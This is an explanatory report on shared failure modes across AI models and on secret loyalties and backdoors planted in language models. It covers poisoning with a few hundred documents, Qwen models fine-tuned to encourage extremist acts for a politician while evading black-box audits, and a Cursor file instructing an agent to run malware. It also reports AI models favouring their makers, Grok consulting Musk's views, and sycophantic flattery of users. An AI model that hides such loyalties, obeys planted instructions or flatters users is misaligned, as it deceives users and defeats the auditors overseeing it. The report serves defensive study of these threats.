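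Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews for the same job. If the models had ranked people independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interviews. In the simulation, around 20% received none. The models may have been right to reject some of those applicants, but the result shows that a change of model gives an applicant few extra chances.

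The same problem arises when one AI writes software and another reviews it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from earlier work on software reliability:

chance that a flaw gets through = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two rates rise together on the same tasks. Suppose the writer introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and the reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If the rates are unrelated, 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. Now suppose 10% of the tasks are hard, and both rates are 55% on those and 5% on the rest. Both rates still average 10%, but the share of tasks with an undetected flaw rises to 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%.

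A company can measure this before it relies on a pair of models. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 would mean the two models fail independently. In the example, the ratio is 32.5% divided by 10%, or 3.25. Buying from separate vendors does not guarantee a ratio near 1, because the vendors may have trained their models on the same public code.

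### Forty-eight programs and one popular error

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

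Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed an entry test. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same error: they calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. The error appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' tools.

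Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three, and the share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures in the collection.

The failures that remained look like a single shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. If all eighteen failed on the same 419 cases, 31% of the groups would contain at least two of them, and their majority vote would be wrong on those cases. The groups would then average 131 failures, which is what Ron and colleagues found.

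Those 419 cases are only 0.04% of the random tests, so such a group is very reliable in ordinary use. But an attacker who discovered the shared error and could control the input could choose those cases deliberately and make the group fail every time.

### Better traders and a riskier market

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 market scenarios to look for shared trading behaviour. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining part was more similar between more capable models, while having the same provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs compared come from only seven models, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

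As with correlated failures among instances, adding more traders does not average away the part of this behaviour they share. In this experiment, a single model's leftover behaviour had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across more traders could not reduce the variance below 0.010.

The researchers then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. When they replaced random traders with AI traders that had a good estimate of the value, the price followed the true value more closely. Next they gave every AI trader the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only these traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

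Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, moved the price in the right direction with 42% of its trades. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so with 54%, and a Gemini model with 68%. That order fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The comments also included an instruction for the traders to act on the lower estimate, so a model that follows instructions well might do worse for that reason.

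Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the experiment did not test whether a mix of families would have done better. Models in a mixed market would still have read the same false comments.

### The case for one algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that sharing an algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose. They focus on hiring, where critics usually object that an applicant rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. But if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the next employer moves down the list. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the results come from one ranking rather than the interaction of many.

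Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that several independent algorithms contain more information than one, so together they can choose better candidates. They answer that the algorithms can be combined into a single one, called an ensemble, that every employer then uses. In their simulations, each employer's algorithm estimated the quality of 1,000 candidates with a random error whose standard deviation was 0.5. Averaging n independent estimates reduces that to 0.5/√n, or 0.1 with 25 employers. Employers using the ensemble hired the best candidates, followed closely by those using separate algorithms. Those sharing an ordinary algorithm did worst.

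This calculation assumes independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible. If the correlation between any two algorithms' errors were 0.5, averaging 25 algorithms would reduce the standard deviation only to about 0.36. An ensemble may also be too expensive, since somebody has to build and maintain every algorithm in it.

Another objection, which they find perhaps the most compelling, is that a shared algorithm that always picks what looks best may give up on a good option after a few unlucky results, and then nobody tries it again. Separate algorithms are less likely to all make that mistake. They prove this for a simple choice between two options, but note that many online platforms deliberately try uncertain options to avoid the problem.

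### What changes when there is an attacker

Hedden and Raghavan do not consider someone who corrupts the algorithm itself. The closest case they discuss is an applicant who games it by raising their score without becoming a better candidate. An ensemble discourages this because gaming one of its algorithms has little effect on the average score.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about the number of jobs does not carry over to attacks. Employers have a fixed number of places to fill, so one applicant's loss is another's gain. But if a backdoor makes a shared assistant leak one customer's files, the other customers' files become no safer, and the assistant may leak those too. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their reasoning is weaker where places are not limited, and give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

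The case for an ensemble is stronger, but how strong depends on what the attacker can corrupt. The table compares three arrangements for ten employers whose models score applicants from 0 to 1.

| What the attacker corrupts | One shared model | A different model for each employer | One service that averages ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Every employer's scores | One employer's scores | Every employer's scores, by at most 0.1 |
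| The code that combines the scores | Does not apply | Does not apply | Every employer's scores, without limit |
| A document that all the models read | Every employer's scores | Possibly every employer's scores | Possibly every employer's scores |

The method of combining scores matters too. One ensemble that Hedden and Raghavan describe gives each candidate the highest score from any of the algorithms. This can work when errors are accidental and rarely extreme, but an attacker could get anybody hired by corrupting one algorithm out of a hundred. Averaging the scores limits the damage. One corrupted model can't change a majority vote unless the others are almost evenly split, but the vote fails when most of the models are corrupted, just as a vote over retrieved passages fails when most of them are planted.

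Even that protection depends on where the models came from. If six of the ten are fine-tuned from the same backdoored base model, the attacker controls the majority by corrupting only that base model. Whoever runs the service can also alter every result without touching any of the models, as the person who edited Grok's system prompt did. An ensemble therefore defends well against one bad component, but it adds a new shared component that needs at least as much protection as the model it replaces.

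### Making the differences real

Using a second provider helps most when the fault is specific to the first, such as tampered weights, a doctored system prompt or a bad update, because work that runs on the second provider's model is unaffected. A second provider alone is not enough to protect against weaknesses that several models share. The models also have to differ in ways that affect how they fail.

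Digit-recognition experiments show that using different models can help, at least for small models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues built one pool of 20 models that differed only in their starting weights and another that also varied the design and training data. Breaking the second pool took more distinct attacks, even as the attacks grew stronger.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to use a single dataset to train models that make different mistakes. If a model has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular person, three models trained on separate parts of the data, each large enough to train an accurate model, will all misjudge that person only 0.1% of the time. Training three times on the same data helps only if the mistake came from chance in the training process. If the data contain nobody like that person, all three models may misjudge them,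 and the only general remedy is more data.

Training models on separate data could make poisoning harder, though Cohen and colleagues did not study poisoning. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor, but 100 were not. If a developer divided its data at random among ten models, each would receive about 25 of the 250, so an attacker who wanted to be sure of planting the backdoor in all ten would need roughly 2,500. One determined person could still write that many. Each model would also learn from only a tenth of the data, which is a serious disadvantage for a company competing to have the best model.

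It may be cheaper to add checks that do not use a language model. Ghanem recommends code analysers, automated tests and mathematical proofs, which do not share a model's blind spots for the kinds of flaw they cover. But a check helps only if it covers the right flaw. The 200 random cases in Ron and colleagues' entry test missed the geometry error. A test with three points almost in a line, where the circle through all three is far too large, would have exposed the error in every program that contained it, whichever model wrote it.

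## A hidden loyalty in a widely used model

The geometry error in those programs was an accident that nobody stood to gain from, but someone could also design a fault in a model for their own benefit. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without telling the people who run, audit or use it. The paper calls this actor the principal, and it could be a government, a company or a single executive. "Loyalty" here describes how the model behaves and does not imply that it has feelings.

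No confirmed case of a hidden loyalty in a deployed model is publicly known, so this is a threat scenario, though researchers have tested parts of it. A hidden loyalty must be both intentional and secret. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5 were deliberate, but the company had disclosed them in its system card. The February 2025 instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump comes closer, but users could read it in the system prompt.

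### When the loyalty activates and what the model does

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes secret loyalties as varying in how broadly they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | The model takes a fixed action | The model chooses its action |
|---|---|---|
| Activates on a narrow trigger | Inserts a particular security flaw when its input contains a password | Does whatever would best help the principal once its input contains the password |
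| Can activate in any conversation | Recommends the principal's company whenever the subject comes up | Looks for chances to help the principal in every task and picks the method |

The first combination is an ordinary backdoor. Researchers have built models with fairly narrow loyalties, but Kwon and colleagues are unsure whether current methods could produce the broadest kind. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that models did not yet have the situational awareness, intelligence or independence to scheme on someone's behalf in this way. Models are improving so fast that this judgement may already be out of date.

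The broadest kind of hidden loyalty would combine uniform and targeted manipulation, as a backdoor does, but without a fixed trigger. Every copy of the model would have the loyalty and would use the conversation to work out whether to act on it. A student might get honest help with an essay while a defence ministry got a slightly worse plan from the same model. The designer of a backdoor has to guess which phrase will turn up in the right place, but a loyal model could respond to opportunities that nobody had foreseen. The attacker would also pay nothing extra per victim, because the victims would be paying to run the copies.

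In exchange, the attacker gives up control. Suppose the copies handle ten million conversations a day, and in one in a million the model misjudges the situation and acts clumsily enough that the user could notice. That makes ten such attempts a day, and a user might save and publish any of them.

### From one insider to later generations of models

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that secret loyalties could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in a country. The evidence is stronger for some steps of their argument than for others.

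Somebody first has to insert the loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to do it, though a senior employee, a government official or a foreign state might too. They accept that secretly doing this to a prominent model would have been very difficult in 2025 because it takes a lot of technical work. They expect it to become easier once AI systems do most AI research, since an executive could order those systems to do the work without involving any colleagues.

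Outsiders have already planted behaviours simpler than a hidden loyalty in AI models. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and that users could then get past the model's safeguards. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor that produced gibberish. Neither behaviour is close to a loyalty, and nobody has publicly shown that an insider could secretly put one into a leading model.

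The loyalty must then escape detection. Davidson and colleagues argue that it might, because auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, and the company may not let them examine the weights or the training data. Experiments on small models provide partial evidence that a hidden loyalty can go undetected.

An attacker who has corrupted a model needs no further attack to spread it, because customers adopt the model for its ordinary abilities. Kwon and colleagues note that leading models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws to American software. The developer finds out nine months later and can replace the model, but its customers can't tell which code written in that time is safe.

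Next, a loyal model that helps to build its successor could pass on its loyalty, and that successor could do the same. By the time an army tests a model, the original tampering might be several generations old. This step is mostly conjecture, though parts of it have some evidence. Distillation can pass traits between related models, and the Claude model that Balcells Obeso and colleagues tested could write training data that corrupted a small model, though it did so on the researchers' instructions. Nobody has shown a model secretly passing a loyalty through the full training of a successor.

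Each handover would also have to work. If each had an 80% chance of success, the loyalty would have about a 33% chance of surviving five generations. At 95%, it would have about a 77% chance. However, an insider still at the company could repair a failed handover.

The last step, in which loyal military systems carry out a coup, is entirely conjecture. It requires much more capable AI than existed in 2025, and governments and armies that depend on that AI. *Secretly Loyal AIs* argues that an attacker would have gained nothing by subverting a model like Claude 4 Opus, and would wait for one that could stage a coup, persuade people with superhuman skill or pass on its loyalty. That may be right for someone who wants to take over a country, but a spy agency that only wants flaws in its rivals' software has less reason to wait.

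### Three models loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a secret loyalty to find out whether auditors could detect it. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour an unnamed politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model was meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

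The training data consisted of about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, the model encouraged the user. In others, it refused because the user had not expressed such views or favoured a different politician. The researchers also penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour in ordinary conversations.

All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the test conversations meant to activate it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the refusals, these error rates rose to 22% and 19%. The refusals were contrasting examples that taught the models when not to show the loyalty, as clean data did in Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists.

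Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only their answers. They tried five methods, including asking about hidden loyalties directly and starting an answer for the model to finish. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge. None of the answers revealed the loyalty when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew what kind of conversation activated this one. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers.

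An automated auditor called Petri, which holds conversations with a model, could not reliably tell the loyal models from the originals either. When given the politician and the activating condition, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. An auditor therefore has to compare a suspect model with a clean one, or check whether the suspect model treats other politicians the same way.

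These failures do not necessarily mean that the models were good at hiding the loyalty, which was fragile and often did not appear in conversations unlike the training data. The researchers diluted the poisoned data for three further models with ordinary conversations, and the loyalty appeared in only 3 of 300 Petri audits of those models. A loyalty that does not appear for an auditor may also not appear for many of the users it was meant to influence.

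Checking the training data worked better. The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each diluted training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the training data | How often the loyalty appeared when it should | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

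The last result is based on a single conversation, but one would be enough to start an investigation. But the monitor's task was easy because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts and were fairly common. If an attacker hid 250 documents among the 155 million or so used to train a 13-billion-parameter model, a random sample of 100 would include one of them only about once in 6,000 tries, so a developer would have to screen every document. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could use data that looks innocent, as in the experiments that passed on traits through lists of numbers.

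A more complicated loyalty may leave more evidence to find. The researchers used the same training method to create an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed reply. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the whole training set to reach a 70% success rate.

### Why did Grok 4 look up Elon Musk's views?

Kwon and colleagues also cite Grok 4, a deployed model. In July 2025, users found that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Willison (2025) asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and commented that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel".

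The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

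These searches do not establish that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to follow Musk. Grok's system prompt did not mention his opinions and told it to find sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok used Musk's views as a guide when asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added an instruction that answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The searches were also openly visible, which would be unlikely if xAI had meant to keep the behavior secret.

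Other models can become biased just from being told who they are. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave models lists of good and bad words and had them write one of two AI systems' names beside each. When not told its identity, GPT-4o favoured ChatGPT over its rivals 51% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. One line identifying it as ChatGPT raised this to between 91% and 94%, and one identifying it as a rival lowered it to less than 1%. Models also favoured their own companies and chief executives. Matching names to words is much simpler than searching for an owner's opinions, but the experiment shows that favouritism can arise without anyone asking for it.

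xAI could still have deliberately trained the behaviour into the weights, where the system prompt would show no sign of it, and outsiders have only the company's word that it did not. Grok 4 therefore shows what a loyalty might look like, but it isn't a confirmed example. The same uncertainty applies to Grok's extravagant praise of Musk in November 2025, which Musk blamed on "adversarial prompting", according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

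A subtler bias towards a model's own maker is common. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable when the story was about their own maker, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean always defending their maker and always condemning its rivals. The result may depend on the question. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested models with questions about an AI bubble and a post about advanced AI, and found that Claude models favoured Anthropic, GPT models were neutral and Gemini models leaned against Google. Neither study shows whether any company intended the bias.

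### Would it work, and would anyone notice?

A hidden loyalty has to survive any later training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who inserts one in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The remaining three months might remove it. Inserting it at the end would avoid this, but companies keep updating their models after release. Backdoors have survived further training in several experiments, probably because the new examples did not contain the trigger. A loyalty that could activate in any conversation would lack that protection, unless the model could recognise training and behave well until training ended.

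Training might also produce a broader bias than the attacker wanted. In another of the essay's examples, an attempt to make a model favour North Korea's leader on a few topics makes it favour authoritarian governments in general. The Qwen models mostly avoided this problem, but planted behaviour is not always reliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 models that researchers had given hidden behaviours, including a bias towards Russian interests in policy analysis. Only seven of the 13 showed their intended behaviour clearly enough for the experiment.

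Some of a model's millions of users would probably catch it if it acted on a hidden loyalty often or clumsily, and only one of them has to notice. But Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure a bias that is undetectable in normal use. A model that acted on its loyalty rarely, and only by giving slightly worse advice than it should, could go undetected for a long time. It would also achieve less, so an attacker would have to choose between influence and secrecy.

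A better check is to compare models from rival companies. An attacker who has subverted one company's model has probably not subverted the others, so a government could give the same task to models from three companies and investigate when they disagree. This works well for finding flaws in code, but less well for strategy, where honest models can also disagree. The check fails if a state has agents in several companies, if the models inherited the loyalty from the same teacher model, or if one company gets so far ahead that its rivals' models can't judge its model's work. According to the essay, that last outcome is more likely than not.

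Auditors can also narrow the search by testing for loyalty to specific people. The essay counts about 25 principals worth testing first, such as the heads of AI companies and senior officials of hostile states, and up to 2,000 more if every insider with access to training is included. Testing 25 names in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations, which a large company could afford. Testing 2,000 names in 1,000 situations would take 40 million. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical, so auditors would have to guess well which situations activate the loyalty.

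### Sharing control of training

The most direct defence is to ensure that nobody can change a model alone. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing development among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and applying the same limits to senior executives as to everyone else. They want people to keep control of the separate stages even after AI could run the whole process. Such rules need technical enforcement because people can get round them, as somebody did with xAI's review process for prompt changes in May 2025.

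An executive who wanted a loyal model could try to abolish these rules, but Davidson and colleagues argue that taking away shared decision-making would harm other powerful people, who could resist. They also think that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even rules that can be removed would help. The rules can slow research, which gives companies a legitimate reason to weaken them.

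Good records would help investigators find tampering that the controls had missed. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to receive the training data, the code that generated it, the training code and the history of changes to that code. Companies should also log what their staff ask AI research systems to do. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that these requests are the easiest place to look for tampering, because an attacker who uses an AI research system has to explain the job to it in fairly plain language. But requests made for legitimate safety research can look the same. Lamerton and Roger, for example, trained disloyal assistants on purpose. A reviewer would therefore have to check each suspicious request against the duties of the person who made it.

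Independent auditors need this access because, in the Qwen experiment, the loyalty was visible in the training data but hidden in the model's answers. If a company refuses, Davidson and colleagues suggest that an internal team do the full audit while outsiders do a more limited one. That arrangement is weak if the internal team reports to the executive under suspicion. Banerjee and Aarne propose testing the whole system by having the US government organise security teams to attack AI companies' defences and try to poison their models.

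Davidson and colleagues recommend that military systems come from several suppliers, so that one subverted supplier could not control enough force for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different companies to design their systems, or one model with a hidden loyalty could corrupt them all. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments get their auditing tools from a source independent of the company under examination, because the tools that check for loyalties can be corrupted too. They cite a study by Bowers and co-workers in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content.

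## Signing, staged release and rollback

A poisoned, tampered or disloyal model may pass every test before release, so providers and customers also need measures that limit the damage from faults nobody has found. These measures can reduce the chance of a compromise in a given year (p), the number of people it reaches (N) or the number of days until somebody repairs it (t). Multiplying the three gives a rough estimate of expected harm, in user-days of exposure a year.

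Suppose a service with ten million users has a 2% chance each year of releasing a corrupted update that reaches everyone and takes ten days to fix. The expected harm is 0.02 × 10,000,000 × 10, or 2 million user-days a year. This falls to 1,000 if better controls halve the chance, a staged release stops the update at 1% of users, and a rollback takes one day. But if the fault is a backdoor that passes through the first stage and stays hidden for ten days, the same measures reduce the expected harm only to 1 million user-days.

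| Measure | What it mainly reduces | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Chance of compromise | The training was poisoned, or the attacker controls the publisher's systems |
| Attestation of running systems | Chance of compromise | The attacker can borrow or forge the report |
| Staged release | Number reached | The fault does not appear in the early stages |
| Pinned version | Chance of receiving a bad update | The pinned version is itself faulty or needs a security fix |
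| Rollback | Time until repair | No clean earlier version exists |
| Second supplier | Time without a working model | Nobody notices the fault, or both models share it |

### How a model's signature works

Signing starts with a standard formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a fingerprint, or hash. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Even Lazarus, which edits only seven neurons, would change the fingerprint. Two different files have about a 1 in 10^77 chance of sharing a fingerprint, so nobody can realistically make a tampered model that matches the original.

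An attacker who can replace a model can probably also replace the fingerprint on its download page. The publisher therefore lists the fingerprints of all the model's files in a manifest and signs it with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signature is a separate file stored beside the model. Publishers who don't want to look after a long-term key can use Sigstore, a public service that ties the signature to an identity such as a company email address.

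Signing is most useful when one organisation trains a model and another deploys it. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, describes this as the usual arrangement. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced OpenSSF's free signing tool in April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. The chip company NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has integrated the model-signing standard.

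Users still have to check whose signature it is. Whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI release to Hugging Face could have signed it with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. IBM's instructions therefore have the user specify the IBM email address that should appear in the signature.

A signature also covers only the files that the publisher signed. People who run models at home usually download a quantised version, in which somebody has rounded the weights to save space. Rounding changes nearly all the weights, so the original signature no longer applies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Mir2k's compressed models are an example, since no signature on an original could have verified them. A draft internet standard by Sharif cites research in which malicious weights in quantised models passed standard security checks and worked 88.7%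 of the time. A user could repeat the compression from the signed original and compare fingerprints, but this works only if the software produces exactly the same file each time.

None of this shows that the training was clean. If a developer unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents and signed the result, the signature would still prove that the backdoored model came from that developer. Sharif's draft would extend signing to the training data, which would help an investigator find out later what went into the model, but not which documents were poisoned.

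### Miasma's valid records

In June 2026 attackers got malicious software signed by taking over the system that signs it. Their worm, Miasma, spread through packages, which are pieces of code that programmers download and reuse.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to 29 May, when attackers used a malicious code editor add-on to compromise a GitHub account with access to Red Hat's code. They then published altered versions of 32 packages. Securonix (2026) counted 96 malicious versions and about 80,000 weekly downloads of the packages. The malicious code stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it.

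Each package carried a provenance record identifying the build system that produced it. As Microsoft (2026) explains, these records were authentic because the attackers had used the project's real system to build and release their code. When the worm later used stolen accounts to republish other people's packages, it added forged records. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), the authentic signatures got the packages past scanners that treat signed code as trustworthy.

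Red Hat found no compromised packages in its products. It had not released a new version of the affected web console during the attack, and its release process removes scripts that run at installation, which the attack used to start its malicious code. Removing these scripts works whether or not a package has a valid signature.

The worm reached Microsoft's code on 5 June, three days after Microsoft published its analysis. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a malicious change to one project that added settings files for four programming tools. Opening the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or VS Code could start the malware. In Cursor, the file contained an instruction for the AI agent to run the malware during project setup. Everyone who opened the project would get the same settings, so the attackers only had to plant them once.

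The attackers used the same contributor's account they had used to contaminate a related package 17 days earlier. NSFOCUS suggests that either nobody had replaced the account's stolen access key or the worm had stolen the new one too. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds, which limited how many people the attack could reach but also blocked the work of outside teams that relied on the repositories. Microsoft later restored them all.

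The same method would work on an AI model. An attacker who controlled a developer's release system could sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. Signing protects a model on its way from publisher to user, so the publisher's own controls, such as requiring a second person to approve each release, matter at least as much.

### Changing a model after the check

A signature check normally happens while the model is on disk. To run the model, the computer then copies the weights into its main memory and into the memory of its graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the calculation. Anything that can write to that memory can change the weights after they have passed the check.

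In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium demonstrated in research with NVIDIA that a model can be altered after its file has been checked. In one test, described in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Such attacks can take less than a minute, and users would see no sign of them. The report calls the problem an "integrity gap" between the file that was checked and the model that is answering, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

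The attacker first needs privileged access to the machine. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists several possible routes, including the operating system, the graphics drivers and the firmware (the basic software built into hardware). An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. Both can be right, because the protections help only where operators have them and turn them on.

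*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) cites University of Toronto researchers who reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. Computers often store a model weight as a 16-bit number, which includes an exponent that sets its scale. Flipping the exponent's highest bit can multiply the weight by 65,536, turning 0.02 into about 1,311. Users would quickly notice a model that had lost nearly all its accuracy, so Eclypsium's subtle changes pose the greater risk of hidden manipulation.

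Altering the weights on one machine usually affects fewer people than tampering with the original file. If 1,000 machines share ten million users equally, it affects about 10,000 people. This limited reach suits an attacker targeting one ministry or hospital that has its own machines. Reloading the model removes the change, but if the attacker has altered the firmware, the machine could corrupt each new copy of the weights as it loads. A malicious firmware update sent to all 1,000 machines would affect all ten million users.

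Attestation checks the running system. As a machine starts, a protected part of the hardware takes fingerprints of the software that loads and signs them with its own key. A remote computer compares the signed report with a list of approved software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes one use, releasing a model's weights only to a system that passes. If someone altered the approved software, the fingerprints would not match and the machine would not get the weights. Operators usually combine attestation with confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a running program's memory from the rest of the machine.

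These methods are still hard to use. In a survey reported by VentureBeat, 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production, 57% were trying it out and 84% had difficulty checking attestation reports. The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, came out in September 2026 with a public demonstration that used synthetic evidence, not evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

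Researchers have also found ways to cheat attestation. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes TEE.fail, an attack that uses a valid report from one NVIDIA GPU to vouch for another that has no protection. This works because the report is not tied to a particular protected system. Even a perfect report would establish only that approved software was running the approved weights. If the weights contained a backdoor when the provider approved them, attestation would help ensure that every machine ran them with the backdoor intact.

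### Releasing an update to ten million users

In a staged release, the provider gives an update to a small share of users first and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If the first stage covers 1% of ten million users, a fault found during that stage has reached 100,000 people instead of all ten million.

Suppose each user has ten interactions a day, so the first stage produces a million a day. If users report one affected interaction in 100,000, a fault in every answer would lead to about ten reports on the first day. That should be enough for the provider to stop the release, if somebody reads the reports together.

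A backdoor's trigger may never appear while only 1% of users have the update. If users have about 100 million interactions a day in total and the trigger occurs once in 100 million, it has only about a 3% chance of appearing in three days at that stage. Once everyone has the update, it would appear about once a day. The provider would have to hold the update at 1% for about 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once, and somebody would still have to recognise the strange answer as a fault. If the trigger is a date next year, no stage that ends before then can catch it.

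Choosing first users who differ in language, industry and kind of work can help a little, because a group made up only of the company's own staff might never run into an ordinary customer's problem. The first stage should also run on different types of machine. In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated Weight2Shell, a backdoor that activates only on specific hardware, as reported in The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). It relies on small differences in how chips round numbers. If the first stage ran entirely on one type of chip and the backdoor needed another, the backdoor would not activate during that stage.

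Each stage also has to last long enough for problems to be noticed. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic only after releasing it to everyone. Holding the update at 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users for a few more days would have limited it to about 5 million people. But the users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the model, so a longer trial would have helped only if someone had been checking whether the model flattered users instead of whether users liked it.

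### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

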